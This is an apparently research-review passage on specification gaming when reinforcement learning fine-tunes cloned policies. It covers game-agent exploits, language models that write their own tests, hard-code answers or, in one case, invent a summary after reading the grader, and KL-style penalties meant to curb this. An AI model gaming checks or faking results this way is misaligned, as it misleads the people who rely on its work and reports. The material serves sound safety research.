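Both approaches need a test of whether the agent has done the task. Cloning followed by PPO uses this test as its reward, while reward designers need it to compare versions of their reward. The test can also screen human recordings. For the pick-and-place task, *Habitat-Web* settled on a limit of 0.7 metres between the object and its destination after running trials with workers. The limit had to be strict enough that people couldn't submit a recording without putting the object down properly.

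Completing the test's labels can raise measured success more than collecting extra demonstrations. Missing labels accounted for 27% of the best chair-finding policy's failures, so adding them could raise its measured success by up to eight points. The last 42,000 demonstrations took about 1,300 hours and raised it by four points. New labels would not make that policy better at searching, but if the training houses have similar gaps, filling them would stop PPO from treating correct behaviour as failure.

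Using a vision-language model for the test saves labour but can introduce errors. Two of the researchers behind the 2026 comparison watched videos of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the official scores for simple arm movements, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation was only 0.36 for robots assisting a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Videos don't show everything that matters. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers suspect that a vision-language model would miss such things too, and advise giving it measurements such as force and speed as well as pictures.

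For driving, the test of success may take the most work. Finding a chair either succeeds or fails, but a good journey also depends on safety, time, fuel, comfort, the law and the effect on everyone nearby. Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward represents all these interests. Recordings of good drivers would give a policy a sensible starting point, but PPO would still need a number to maximise, and someone would have to decide how to weigh a minute saved against a small risk of injury.

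## Does starting from demonstrations prevent specification gaming?

Starting from demonstrations can make specification gaming less likely, but it doesn't prevent it. A cloned policy can often learn from a simple success reward, so the designer can leave out shaping terms that an agent might exploit. A policy that begins by acting like a person may also be less likely to stumble on an exploit. A designer can have one benefit without the other. For example, Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent started from a clone but still had a reward with fifteen terms.

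### Fewer reward terms to exploit

Every shaping term rewards something other than success. The StarCraft agents collected such rewards by letting enemy shields regenerate, and the boat did so by circling a lagoon. A reward given only for winning would not have encouraged either behaviour.

This argument works only if cloning can replace the shaping terms. It did for household robots, but not for the longest games. In NetHack, agents win too rarely to learn anything from a reward for winning alone, so researchers usually reward the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going deeper.

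The argument also assumes that an agent can't easily game the success reward. The first StarCraft agents trained without reward shaping gamed theirs. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were going up and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which fought well enough to keep the rewards rising.

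The reward correctly measured who won, but not whether the built-in AI had done the fighting. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

Those agents had no demonstrations, so the case shows only that a sparse reward does not prevent specification gaming by itself. In a similar case, the Pommerman policy did start from a clone, but it still stayed in its corner and let its teammate win. Leaving terms out of the reward can even create a loophole, as may have happened in Klask, where the sparse reward had no penalty for an own goal.

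Sometimes an agent exploits a flaw in the success test. In one NetHack task, the agent must find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent built by Klissarov and colleagues passed the test 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the test recorded a success. Klissarov and colleagues had added a reward for apparent progress, but the agent exploited the test for the task itself.

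Dropping the shaping terms removes only the exploits that depend on them. An agent can still game a sparse reward if the success test or the environment is faulty.

### False crafting in Minecraft

The best-known case of cloning followed by reinforcement learning, an agent trained to play Minecraft, also produced an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in the game's recipe book, a menu where the player clicks on an item and the game lays out its ingredients in a crafting grid. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the ingredients reached the grid, the item appeared in its inventory anyway. The agent had spent no materials and couldn't use the item, and the game didn't count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained, so the agent received the reward.

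The agent learnt to collect the reward for a crafting table in this way. Without a real table, it could not make the wooden pickaxe it needed for everything that followed. The agent was also rewarded for only one crafting table, so making a real one afterwards would have used up wood for no immediate reward.

This happened when the team fine-tuned the general clone, but not when they fine-tuned the early-game clone. The researchers hypothesise that the early-game clone had a stronger tendency to craft items properly because players constantly make real tables and simple tools in the opening minutes of a game. They also suggest that an agent which often reaches the later rewards will stop using the glitch, because a false table doesn't help it reach them.

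Whether real crafting is better than the glitch depends on the rewards that follow the table. Suppose the glitch delivers the table's reward of 1 a hundred steps (five seconds of play) sooner than real crafting. With the team's discount factor of 0.999, the delayed reward is worth about 0.90, so real crafting is better only if the table leads to later rewards worth at least 0.10 on average. If the agent turns one real table in 20 into a wooden pickaxe, which gives a reward of 1, it gains at most 0.05 and the glitch is still better, but one in five is enough to make real crafting the better choice.

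This alone doesn't explain the difference between the clones. Baker and colleagues saw no new behaviour in the early-game clone before reinforcement learning, so it was not making pickaxes either. If the hypothesis is right, the clones must have differed in how often they crafted properly and how often they hit the glitch. Dharna and colleagues give no rates for either.

#### Two accounts that don't quite match

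The published results for the general clone are hard to reconcile with this account. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team thought false crafting was the main reason the general clone failed to learn even the steps leading up to a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues reported that the agent trained from that clone mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and therefore a working crafting table. It got stuck only later, at smelting.

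The false-crafting story may describe an earlier run. Or the agent may have made its tools properly but obtained its furnace through the glitch, which would have earned the furnace reward and left it with nothing to smelt in. This second explanation is a guess, but the team could check it because the game counts crafting events separately from inventory contents.

#### What a single comparison can show

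The comparison used only one training run from each clone. It suggests that the starting policy can affect whether an agent falls into an exploit, but it can't show how often this happens, because a run may hit a glitch early or miss it by luck. The extra videos also changed many of the clone's habits at once. Repeating both runs ten times and counting the false items would be a much better test.

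The comparison also doesn't test demonstrations against no demonstrations, because both agents started from clones. The agent with a random start never learnt to collect logs reliably. Using the recipe book takes accurate mouse movements, which the clones had learnt from people, so cloning probably gave the agent the skill it needed for the exploit. Something similar may have happened in NetHack, where earlier algorithms had never found the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their algorithm found it because knowledge from a language model helped it explore.

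Starting from the early-game clone didn't make the final policy do everything its designers intended either. They rewarded the agent for obtaining torches because torches improve visibility and keep enemies from appearing. But they gave no reward for placing torches, and the agent rarely placed them.

### How PPO amplifies a rare exploit

Suppose a policy can work honestly, which earns a success reward of 1 with probability h, or use an exploit that always earns 1. If it uses the exploit with probability p, its expected return is p + (1 − p)h. The exploit's advantage is

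$$1 - \left[p + (1-p)h\right] = (1-p)(1-h)$$

Only a fraction p of the attempts use the exploit, so the average push towards it is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-h)$$

A human-like starting policy can help in two ways. It may make the exploit rarer, which lowers p. It also succeeds honestly more often, which raises h and leaves less to gain from the exploit. A rare exploit has an advantage of about 0.90 when honest work succeeds 10% of the time, but only 0.05 when honest work succeeds 95% of the time.

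A shaping term often creates a different kind of exploit, which adds a bonus b to what the agent earns by doing the task. The exploit's advantage is (1 − p)b, which doesn't shrink as the agent gets better at the task. This is a good argument for combining a skilled clone with a reward for success alone, because that reward has no bonuses to exploit and the clone's skill reduces how much the agent gains by faking success.

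Rarity gives limited protection because training involves so many attempts. An exploit with one chance in 100,000 per episode would occur about 14 times in the Minecraft agent's 1.4 million episodes, even if PPO never reinforced it, and PPO does reinforce it. If every batch contained examples and each update raised the exploit's probability by a fifth, the probability would grow from 0.1% to 50% in 34 updates. An exploit a hundred times rarer, starting at 0.001%, would take 59 updates, only 25 more.

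Most of the delay before PPO learns a rare exploit is spent waiting for the policy to sample it. With 400 attempts in a batch, an exploit with a probability of 0.001% per attempt appears in only about one batch in 250. Meanwhile, the policy may get better at the intended task, or training may happen to make the exploit less likely. PPO also has to sample rare legitimate solutions before it can reinforce them, so a clone with broad enough coverage to produce them is likely to produce some exploits too.

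### Does the starting rate predict what happens?

The most careful measurements of this process come from language models, which are trained in the same two stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of human text and then in example answers. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model, for example, for writing code that passes tests.

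Many developers use GRPO instead of PPO for this second stage. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and commonly divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes extra weight. If one answer out of 16 receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, its advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the 16 receive a reward of 1, each of those eight has an advantage of 1.

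#### Planting an exploit

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's researchers planted exploits. They asked a language model with about a billion parameters to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They trained a separate model for each word and counted the training steps until half of the model's stories contained that word.

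| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still climbing when training stopped at step 100. Each doubling of the starting frequency above about 1% saved three to five steps, which corresponds to growth of roughly 15% to 26% per step. The pattern is less regular below 1%. At its starting frequency, "Tuesday" would have appeared in fewer than one in five batches of 128 stories, so the early search took up most of the time.

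The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 640 stories. If that was the sample, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, which is too few to rank them with confidence. It is still clear enough that rarer words took longer and that training affected even the rarest.

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect kept the rewarded word the same and changed the task. The model had to write a short text that met rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". Its total reward was

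$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{task}} + w\,R_{\text{word}}$$

where R<sub>task</sub> measured how well it followed the rules, R<sub>word</sub> was 1 if the text contained "silver", and w set the balance between them.

| How the rules earned reward | Task reward during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the text passed every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| For the easiest rule alone | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
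| If the text passed any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit grew fastest when the task was hopeless and slowest when the model could make steady progress. It also grew fairly quickly when the task was already solved. This fits the formula for a bonus, because "silver" increased the reward however well the model did. An exploit that only fakes success would have added nothing once the task was solved. The page gives one figure per condition, so a gap as small as that between 47 and 51 may be due to chance.

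Trying to rule out the exploit could also backfire. The researchers added a rule against using the letter "v", which appears in "silver", but this made the task so much harder that the model learnt to use "silver" anyway.

#### When the starting rate is not enough

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tracked exploits through 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each run had one of two loopholes. In some runs, the model could write its own test function and earn the reward by passing it. In the others, any program that passed the examples printed in the question earned the reward, so the model could type in their answers. Exploits earned the same reward as honest solutions.

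Deng and colleagues defined the onset of gaming as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used an exploit. A policy that gamed more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach this point than one that rarely gamed. Even with the same starting policy, the onset moved when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. Gaming tended to start earlier when they sampled more answers, as would be expected if a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit.

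An exploit that was rare at first could still take over. In the runs where passing the examples was enough, the model often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass them. It hard-coded the expected answers much less often at first, but hard-coding came to dominate.

Specification gaming began earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are rare and there is little to compete with exploits. In the formula above, h is low just when the exploit has had time to spread.

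They also built a simulator to predict the onset. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, and it predicted the median onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset depends on luck and how little one can conclude from a single Minecraft run with each clone. Problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average in real training.

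Part of the apparent conflict between these findings and Prime Intellect's comes from what each set of experiments varied. Prime Intellect changed the rewarded word while keeping the model and task the same, and found the starting rate informative. Deng and colleagues compared policies and training recipes that also differed in other ways, and found that the starting rate did not determine the outcome. But in Prime Intellect's runs with "silver", the onset also moved from 38 steps to 77 with the same exploit, and the starting rates are only one of the simulator's inputs. Both sets of experiments found that initially rare exploits can take over. It is therefore useful for a designer to measure how often a clone uses a known exploit, but a low rate does not guarantee that the exploit will stay rare.

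#### Exploits that work everywhere

How widely an exploit works also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

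Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, though the ten runs varied so much that this small rise could be chance. With a larger learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points and increased in all ten runs.

This happens because the same network is used for all the problems. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give that answer on the others, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems where the wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered.

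By analogy, the chair-finding robot should not learn much from a labelling mistake in one house, because the same behaviour fails in other houses. The recipe-book glitch works in every Minecraft world, so every episode can reinforce it. However, a multiplication network with about 100,000 parameters is very different from either system, and the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate.

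### Language models after reinforcement learning

The planted exploits show how gaming grows during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how much of it remains in finished models given other tasks. The paper introduces eight test settings. In one, the model has to summarise a set of articles, but one file is empty, and an automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. In another, the model is short of its sales target and can reach it by logging an invalid sale.

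The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed the tests more often afterwards, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with coding, possibly because many of the training tasks involved programming. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it.

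Part of the increase may reflect greater skill. The earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to game them. Similarly, the Minecraft agent with a random start never got far enough to use the recipe book.

The smallest increase came from a pair of OLMo models. The earlier one had already been trained to imitate the written reasoning of two other models, both trained with reinforcement learning, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues were not surprised by the small gap. Demonstrations from a trained agent can pass on its specification gaming as well as its skills, so the benefit of a human-like start depends on who gave the demonstrations.

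Language models also differ from game and robot policies in how they find exploits. The Minecraft agent had to find the glitch by trial and error, but a language model has read about tests, targets and ways around them, and it can sometimes inspect the scoring program. In one summarising test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file was empty, opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

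The behaviour also carries over to new tasks. These models gamed tests that were not part of their training, whereas false crafting is useless outside Minecraft. A habit of looking for loopholes can cause trouble later, even when the loopholes were not in the training tasks.

The language-model results don't include a model trained without behaviour cloning. Developers don't train large language models by reinforcement learning from a random start, because such a model would almost never produce a readable answer to reward. The four pairs therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to a cloned policy, but not whether cloning made gaming more or less common.

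## Can keeping the policy close to the demonstrations stop gaming?

A KL penalty applied throughout training can keep a rare exploit rare, but it has to be strong relative to the extra reward from the exploit, and a penalty that strong also limits legitimate improvement. Starting from a cloned policy doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually drift, and neither does PPO's clipping, which restricts only individual updates.

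### Two ways to measure the distance

Write π<sub>0</sub> for the cloned policy and π for the policy in training. KL divergence has two versions, because it averages over one policy's behaviour and not the other's:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_x \pi_0(x)\log\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Forward KL averages over the clone's actions, while reverse KL averages over the current policy's actions. Baker and colleagues used forward KL for their Minecraft agent, while language-model developers usually use reverse KL. The table gives both for three changes in behaviour, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

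| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 3.9 |
| An exploit rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 8.5 |
| A skill falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million | 1.06 | 0.11 |

Forward KL is better for preventing forgetting, which was the Minecraft team's purpose. But the penalty hardly depends on how unusual a new behaviour was for the clone, so it does little to prevent exploits.

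### What a fixed penalty settles on

Let x be a whole behaviour, such as a complete answer or a complete attempt at a task, and let r(x) be its reward. With a reverse penalty of strength β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

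$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is zero when two policies match and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. It gives each behaviour the clone's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

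Suppose the clone uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. The exploit earns a reward of 2 and honest behaviour earns 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000, and the policy ends up using it in 69% of attempts. The next table shows the same calculation for stronger penalties, and for two useful skills that also earn 1 more than the alternative.

| Penalty β | Exploit, starting at 0.01% | Skill, starting at 1% | Skill, starting at 10% |
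|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 6.9% | 45% |

A penalty of 0.5 keeps the exploit negligible, but it also keeps a skill that the clone shows in a tenth of attempts below half of attempts after fine-tuning. The penalty's effect depends only on how often the clone showed a behaviour and how much reward that behaviour earns. It would therefore suppress a clever solution that the clone finds once in 10,000 attempts just as much as it suppresses the exploit.

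Rarity also helps less than one might expect. The policy uses the exploit in more than half its attempts once the exploit's extra reward exceeds β log(1/p), where p is its starting probability. Lowering p from one in ten thousand to one in a million raises that threshold by only half.

An exploit that fakes success is less of a problem if it earns the same reward as honest success. Both probabilities are then multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of fake to honest successes stays the same as in the clone. But if the clone can't do the task honestly, the only alternative to the exploit is failure. With a reward of 1 for the exploit and 0 for failure, the exploit's probability grows from 0.01% to 69% at β = 0.1, as before.

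With forward KL, the same exploit ends up with a probability of about 90%, 80% and 50% for the three strengths, almost regardless of how rare it was. Baker and colleagues' penalty faded during training, and so did any protection it gave against gaming, because as β approaches zero, the best policy under either version puts nearly all its probability on whatever earns the most reward.

These percentages describe the optimum, which PPO may never reach. The formula also assumes that the policy alone determines x. That holds for a language model writing one answer, but a robot's attempt depends partly on the house it is in.

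### Rewards with extreme errors

All of this requires the sum Z to be finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where it is infinite. The paper splits the written reward into the true value of a behaviour plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the clone's own behaviour, the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the clone.

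The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to roughly 1/t and leaves everything else nearly unchanged. That adds at least about 1 to the average reward. The cost depends on how rare such rewards were to begin with:

| Rewards above | New probability | KL if the old chance was 1/t<sup>3</sup> | KL if it was e<sup>−t</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

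In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's divergence from the clone falls towards zero as t grows, so no fixed penalty on divergence prevents this gaming. The policy behaves like the clone nearly all the time but occasionally does something that earns an enormous, mistaken reward. If true value has no such heavy tail, the policy's true value ends up no better than the clone's.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the first row, PPO would have to reinforce an event that the clone produces once in a billion attempts. The version for policies also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the reward depends only on the final state, as it does when a model scores a finished text.

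Kwa and colleagues point out that a designer can also avoid the problem by limiting the reward. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise has no extreme values, so this argument doesn't apply to the simple success reward that cloning makes possible. The previous argument still applies, because the exploit in the worked example needed only one extra point. Limits can also introduce errors. For example, if a stock-trading agent's reward is capped, all losses beyond the limit receive the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the larger ones.

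When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit, provided that value has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, networks that score text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they doubt that the independence assumption holds in practice, since earlier experiments found that optimising heavily for such models' scores makes answers worse.

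### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

How well a penalty for leaving the clone works depends on how good the clone is. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024) point out that a policy can be close to an imitator that is itself close to the demonstrator, and still be infinitely far from the demonstrator. Suppose a person never presses a certain button and the clone presses it 1% of the time. The forward KL from person to clone is only 0.01. A policy that also presses it 1% of the time matches the clone exactly, but its reverse KL from the person is infinite.

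Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and favours those with short programs. For any explanation that fits the recordings, another agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises the reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore incurs a one-off penalty of about 14 nats, however long it carries on.

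More demonstrations don't remove the problem. As they accumulate, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This imitator is impossible to compute, so no real network is one. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is bad and that the agent is clever enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to see whether the argument's main steps hold for a real model. They used PPO to train an agent to play a teacher in a chat with a student, played by the language model Mixtral. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent also started from Mixtral and had a fixed limit on reverse KL for the whole conversation.

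With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learnt to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both were silent, staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

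They first tried an ordinary fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty, the agent never started learning. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A small divergence at each step therefore gives little assurance against gaming in a long task. At 0.02 nats per step, a 500-step search for a chair adds up to 10 nats.

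Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible explanation of the demonstrator, and uses the leftover probability for asking a person for help. If any plausible explanation gives pressing the button zero probability, the imitator never presses it. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the approach conflicts with PPO's need for useful actions to stay available. Wagenmaker and colleagues kept such actions available by deliberately making their clone more uncertain in rarely seen situations, whereas the pessimistic imitator withholds them until somebody has demonstrated them or answered a request for help.

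### Choosing from the clone's better attempts

A quantilizer limits exploits without any penalty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximise a score (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks a trusted policy's behaviours by reward and picks one at random from the best fraction q, so no behaviour can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy.

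With q at 1%, the exploit that started at a probability of 0.01% ends up at 1%, however large its reward. This is the main difference from a KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, raising the exploit's reward from 2 to 3 would raise its final probability from 1.5% to 69%. With q still at 1%, a useful skill that starts at 1% becomes nearly certain if only the exploit has a higher reward, but one that starts at 0.1% can't get beyond 10%.

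*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely to be safe. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. A cloned policy is one possible source, subject to the doubts above about unfamiliar situations.

The method is hard to use on physical robots because picking from the top 1% takes about a hundred attempts for every one used, and a robot can't undo the other 99. Choosing each action separately avoids this but ruins the guarantee, since ten choices with q at 10% could make a sequence ten billion times as likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation in general as a safety measure because it reduces performance too much.

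### Penalising where the policy goes

Small changes in a policy's actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent whose reward counts the price of insulin can give slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stay close to those of a sensible policy while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this case to argue for penalising changes in how often the policy visits each situation.

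They assume that the written reward and the intended one have a correlation of c across the situations and actions of a trusted base policy. The intended return J then obeys

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

The tilde marks the written reward, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. μ is the share of time a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps discounted. If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has improved on the base policy by the designer's standard.

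The χ² term penalises a shift towards rare situations much more heavily than KL does. If an exploit takes up 0.01% of the base policy's time and half of the new policy's, the reverse KL is 3.9 but χ² is about 2,500. With a correlation of 0.9, the written return would have to rise by nearly 22 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

To apply this with PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to distinguish the situations the two policies encounter, and subtract from the reward a penalty based on its output. They tested the method on five tasks whose rewards are known to be easy to game. The scores below measure the intended reward, so higher is better. Each is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

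| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

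Every penalty prevented the collapse. The benefit of including situations in the penalty is clearest in the glucose task, where χ² on actions alone scored −74.8, no better than the base policy, while KL on situations and actions scored −48.9. For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each answer is a single choice.

These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the team chose each penalty's strength using the intended reward, which a designer normally can't measure. The bound also excludes policies that visit situations the base policy never visits, and an exploit may involve such a visit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the trained policies still visited such situations because the discriminator had too little training to recognise them. Training it more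 thoroughly reduced these visits. Their method trains the policy for the worst-case intended reward consistent with the assumed correlation. It improved worst-case scores but still relies on the discriminator. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no unvisited situations, but the researchers can't rule out that it missed some.

### A penalty under a different prompt

In the experiments above, less gaming mostly came with less progress. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues report a penalty that seems to avoid much of this trade-off. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with GRPO. The checker had a loophole. It called a function named run_tests that the model could write itself, so an empty test earned as much reward as a correct solution.

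During training, each problem came after a system prompt, a standing instruction to act as an expert programmer. An ordinary KL penalty compares the model with its original version under that same prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead applied reverse KL to the model's answers with no system prompt, leaving its behaviour under the programmer prompt free to change. They call this persona-preserving regularisation. The idea is that a model's default character influences its behaviour under every prompt, so preserving that character also limits how far its behaviour changes under other prompts.

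They counted an answer as gaming if it faked the test and its solution was wrong. The table averages three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, mean of four prompts | Gaming, training prompt | Gaming when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO alone | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
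| Penalty without the prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The stronger ordinary penalty stopped the gaming, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt. The new penalty also stopped the gaming and kept most of the accuracy gain. Even with the new penalty at a fifth of its usual weight, gaming stayed at or below 0.7%, except under a prompt that described the loophole and encouraged its use. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

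The drop in gaming is far too large to be due to chance. The advantage in accuracy is less certain. Under the training prompt, accuracy is 3.5 points higher than with the ordinary penalty, or about five of the 150 test problems, and the standard deviations across the three runs are 3.8 and 1.8 points.

It is also unclear why the penalty works under a prompt it doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it makes the exploit rarer under every prompt, so the model seldom tries it during training and there is little to reinforce. This is consistent with their tests, in which the untrained model never used the exploit. In other experiments, they taught Qwen3-4B to game programming tests directly from examples, under a general assistant prompt. The penalty cut gaming under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but under the training prompt the rate was 74.2% with the penalty and 69.0% without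 it. If reinforcement learning found an exploit despite the penalty, the model might game only under its training prompt, and tests that use another prompt would miss it.

### What to measure in games and robots

None of these experiments fine-tuned a policy cloned from human play or robot steering. For such a policy, the first thing to measure is the total divergence that legitimate improvement requires. Making a one-in-10,000 exploit nearly certain requires about 9 nats. Suppose a Minecraft clone attacks a tree with 95% probability at each step and PPO raises this to 99%. Over the 60 steps needed for one log, that adds about 1.5 nats, so the eight logs in the milestone reward require about 12. Legitimate skill in a long task consists of thousands of small corrections, and a penalty on total divergence may limit these more than it limits one quick exploit.

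A penalty on situations unlike those in the demonstrations might suit such tasks better, if a discriminator can detect the exploit from the policy's observations. This could be difficult in Minecraft, where a falsely crafted table looks much like a real one in the inventory. Testing the discriminator on recordings of known exploits before any reinforcement learning would show whether it can detect them.

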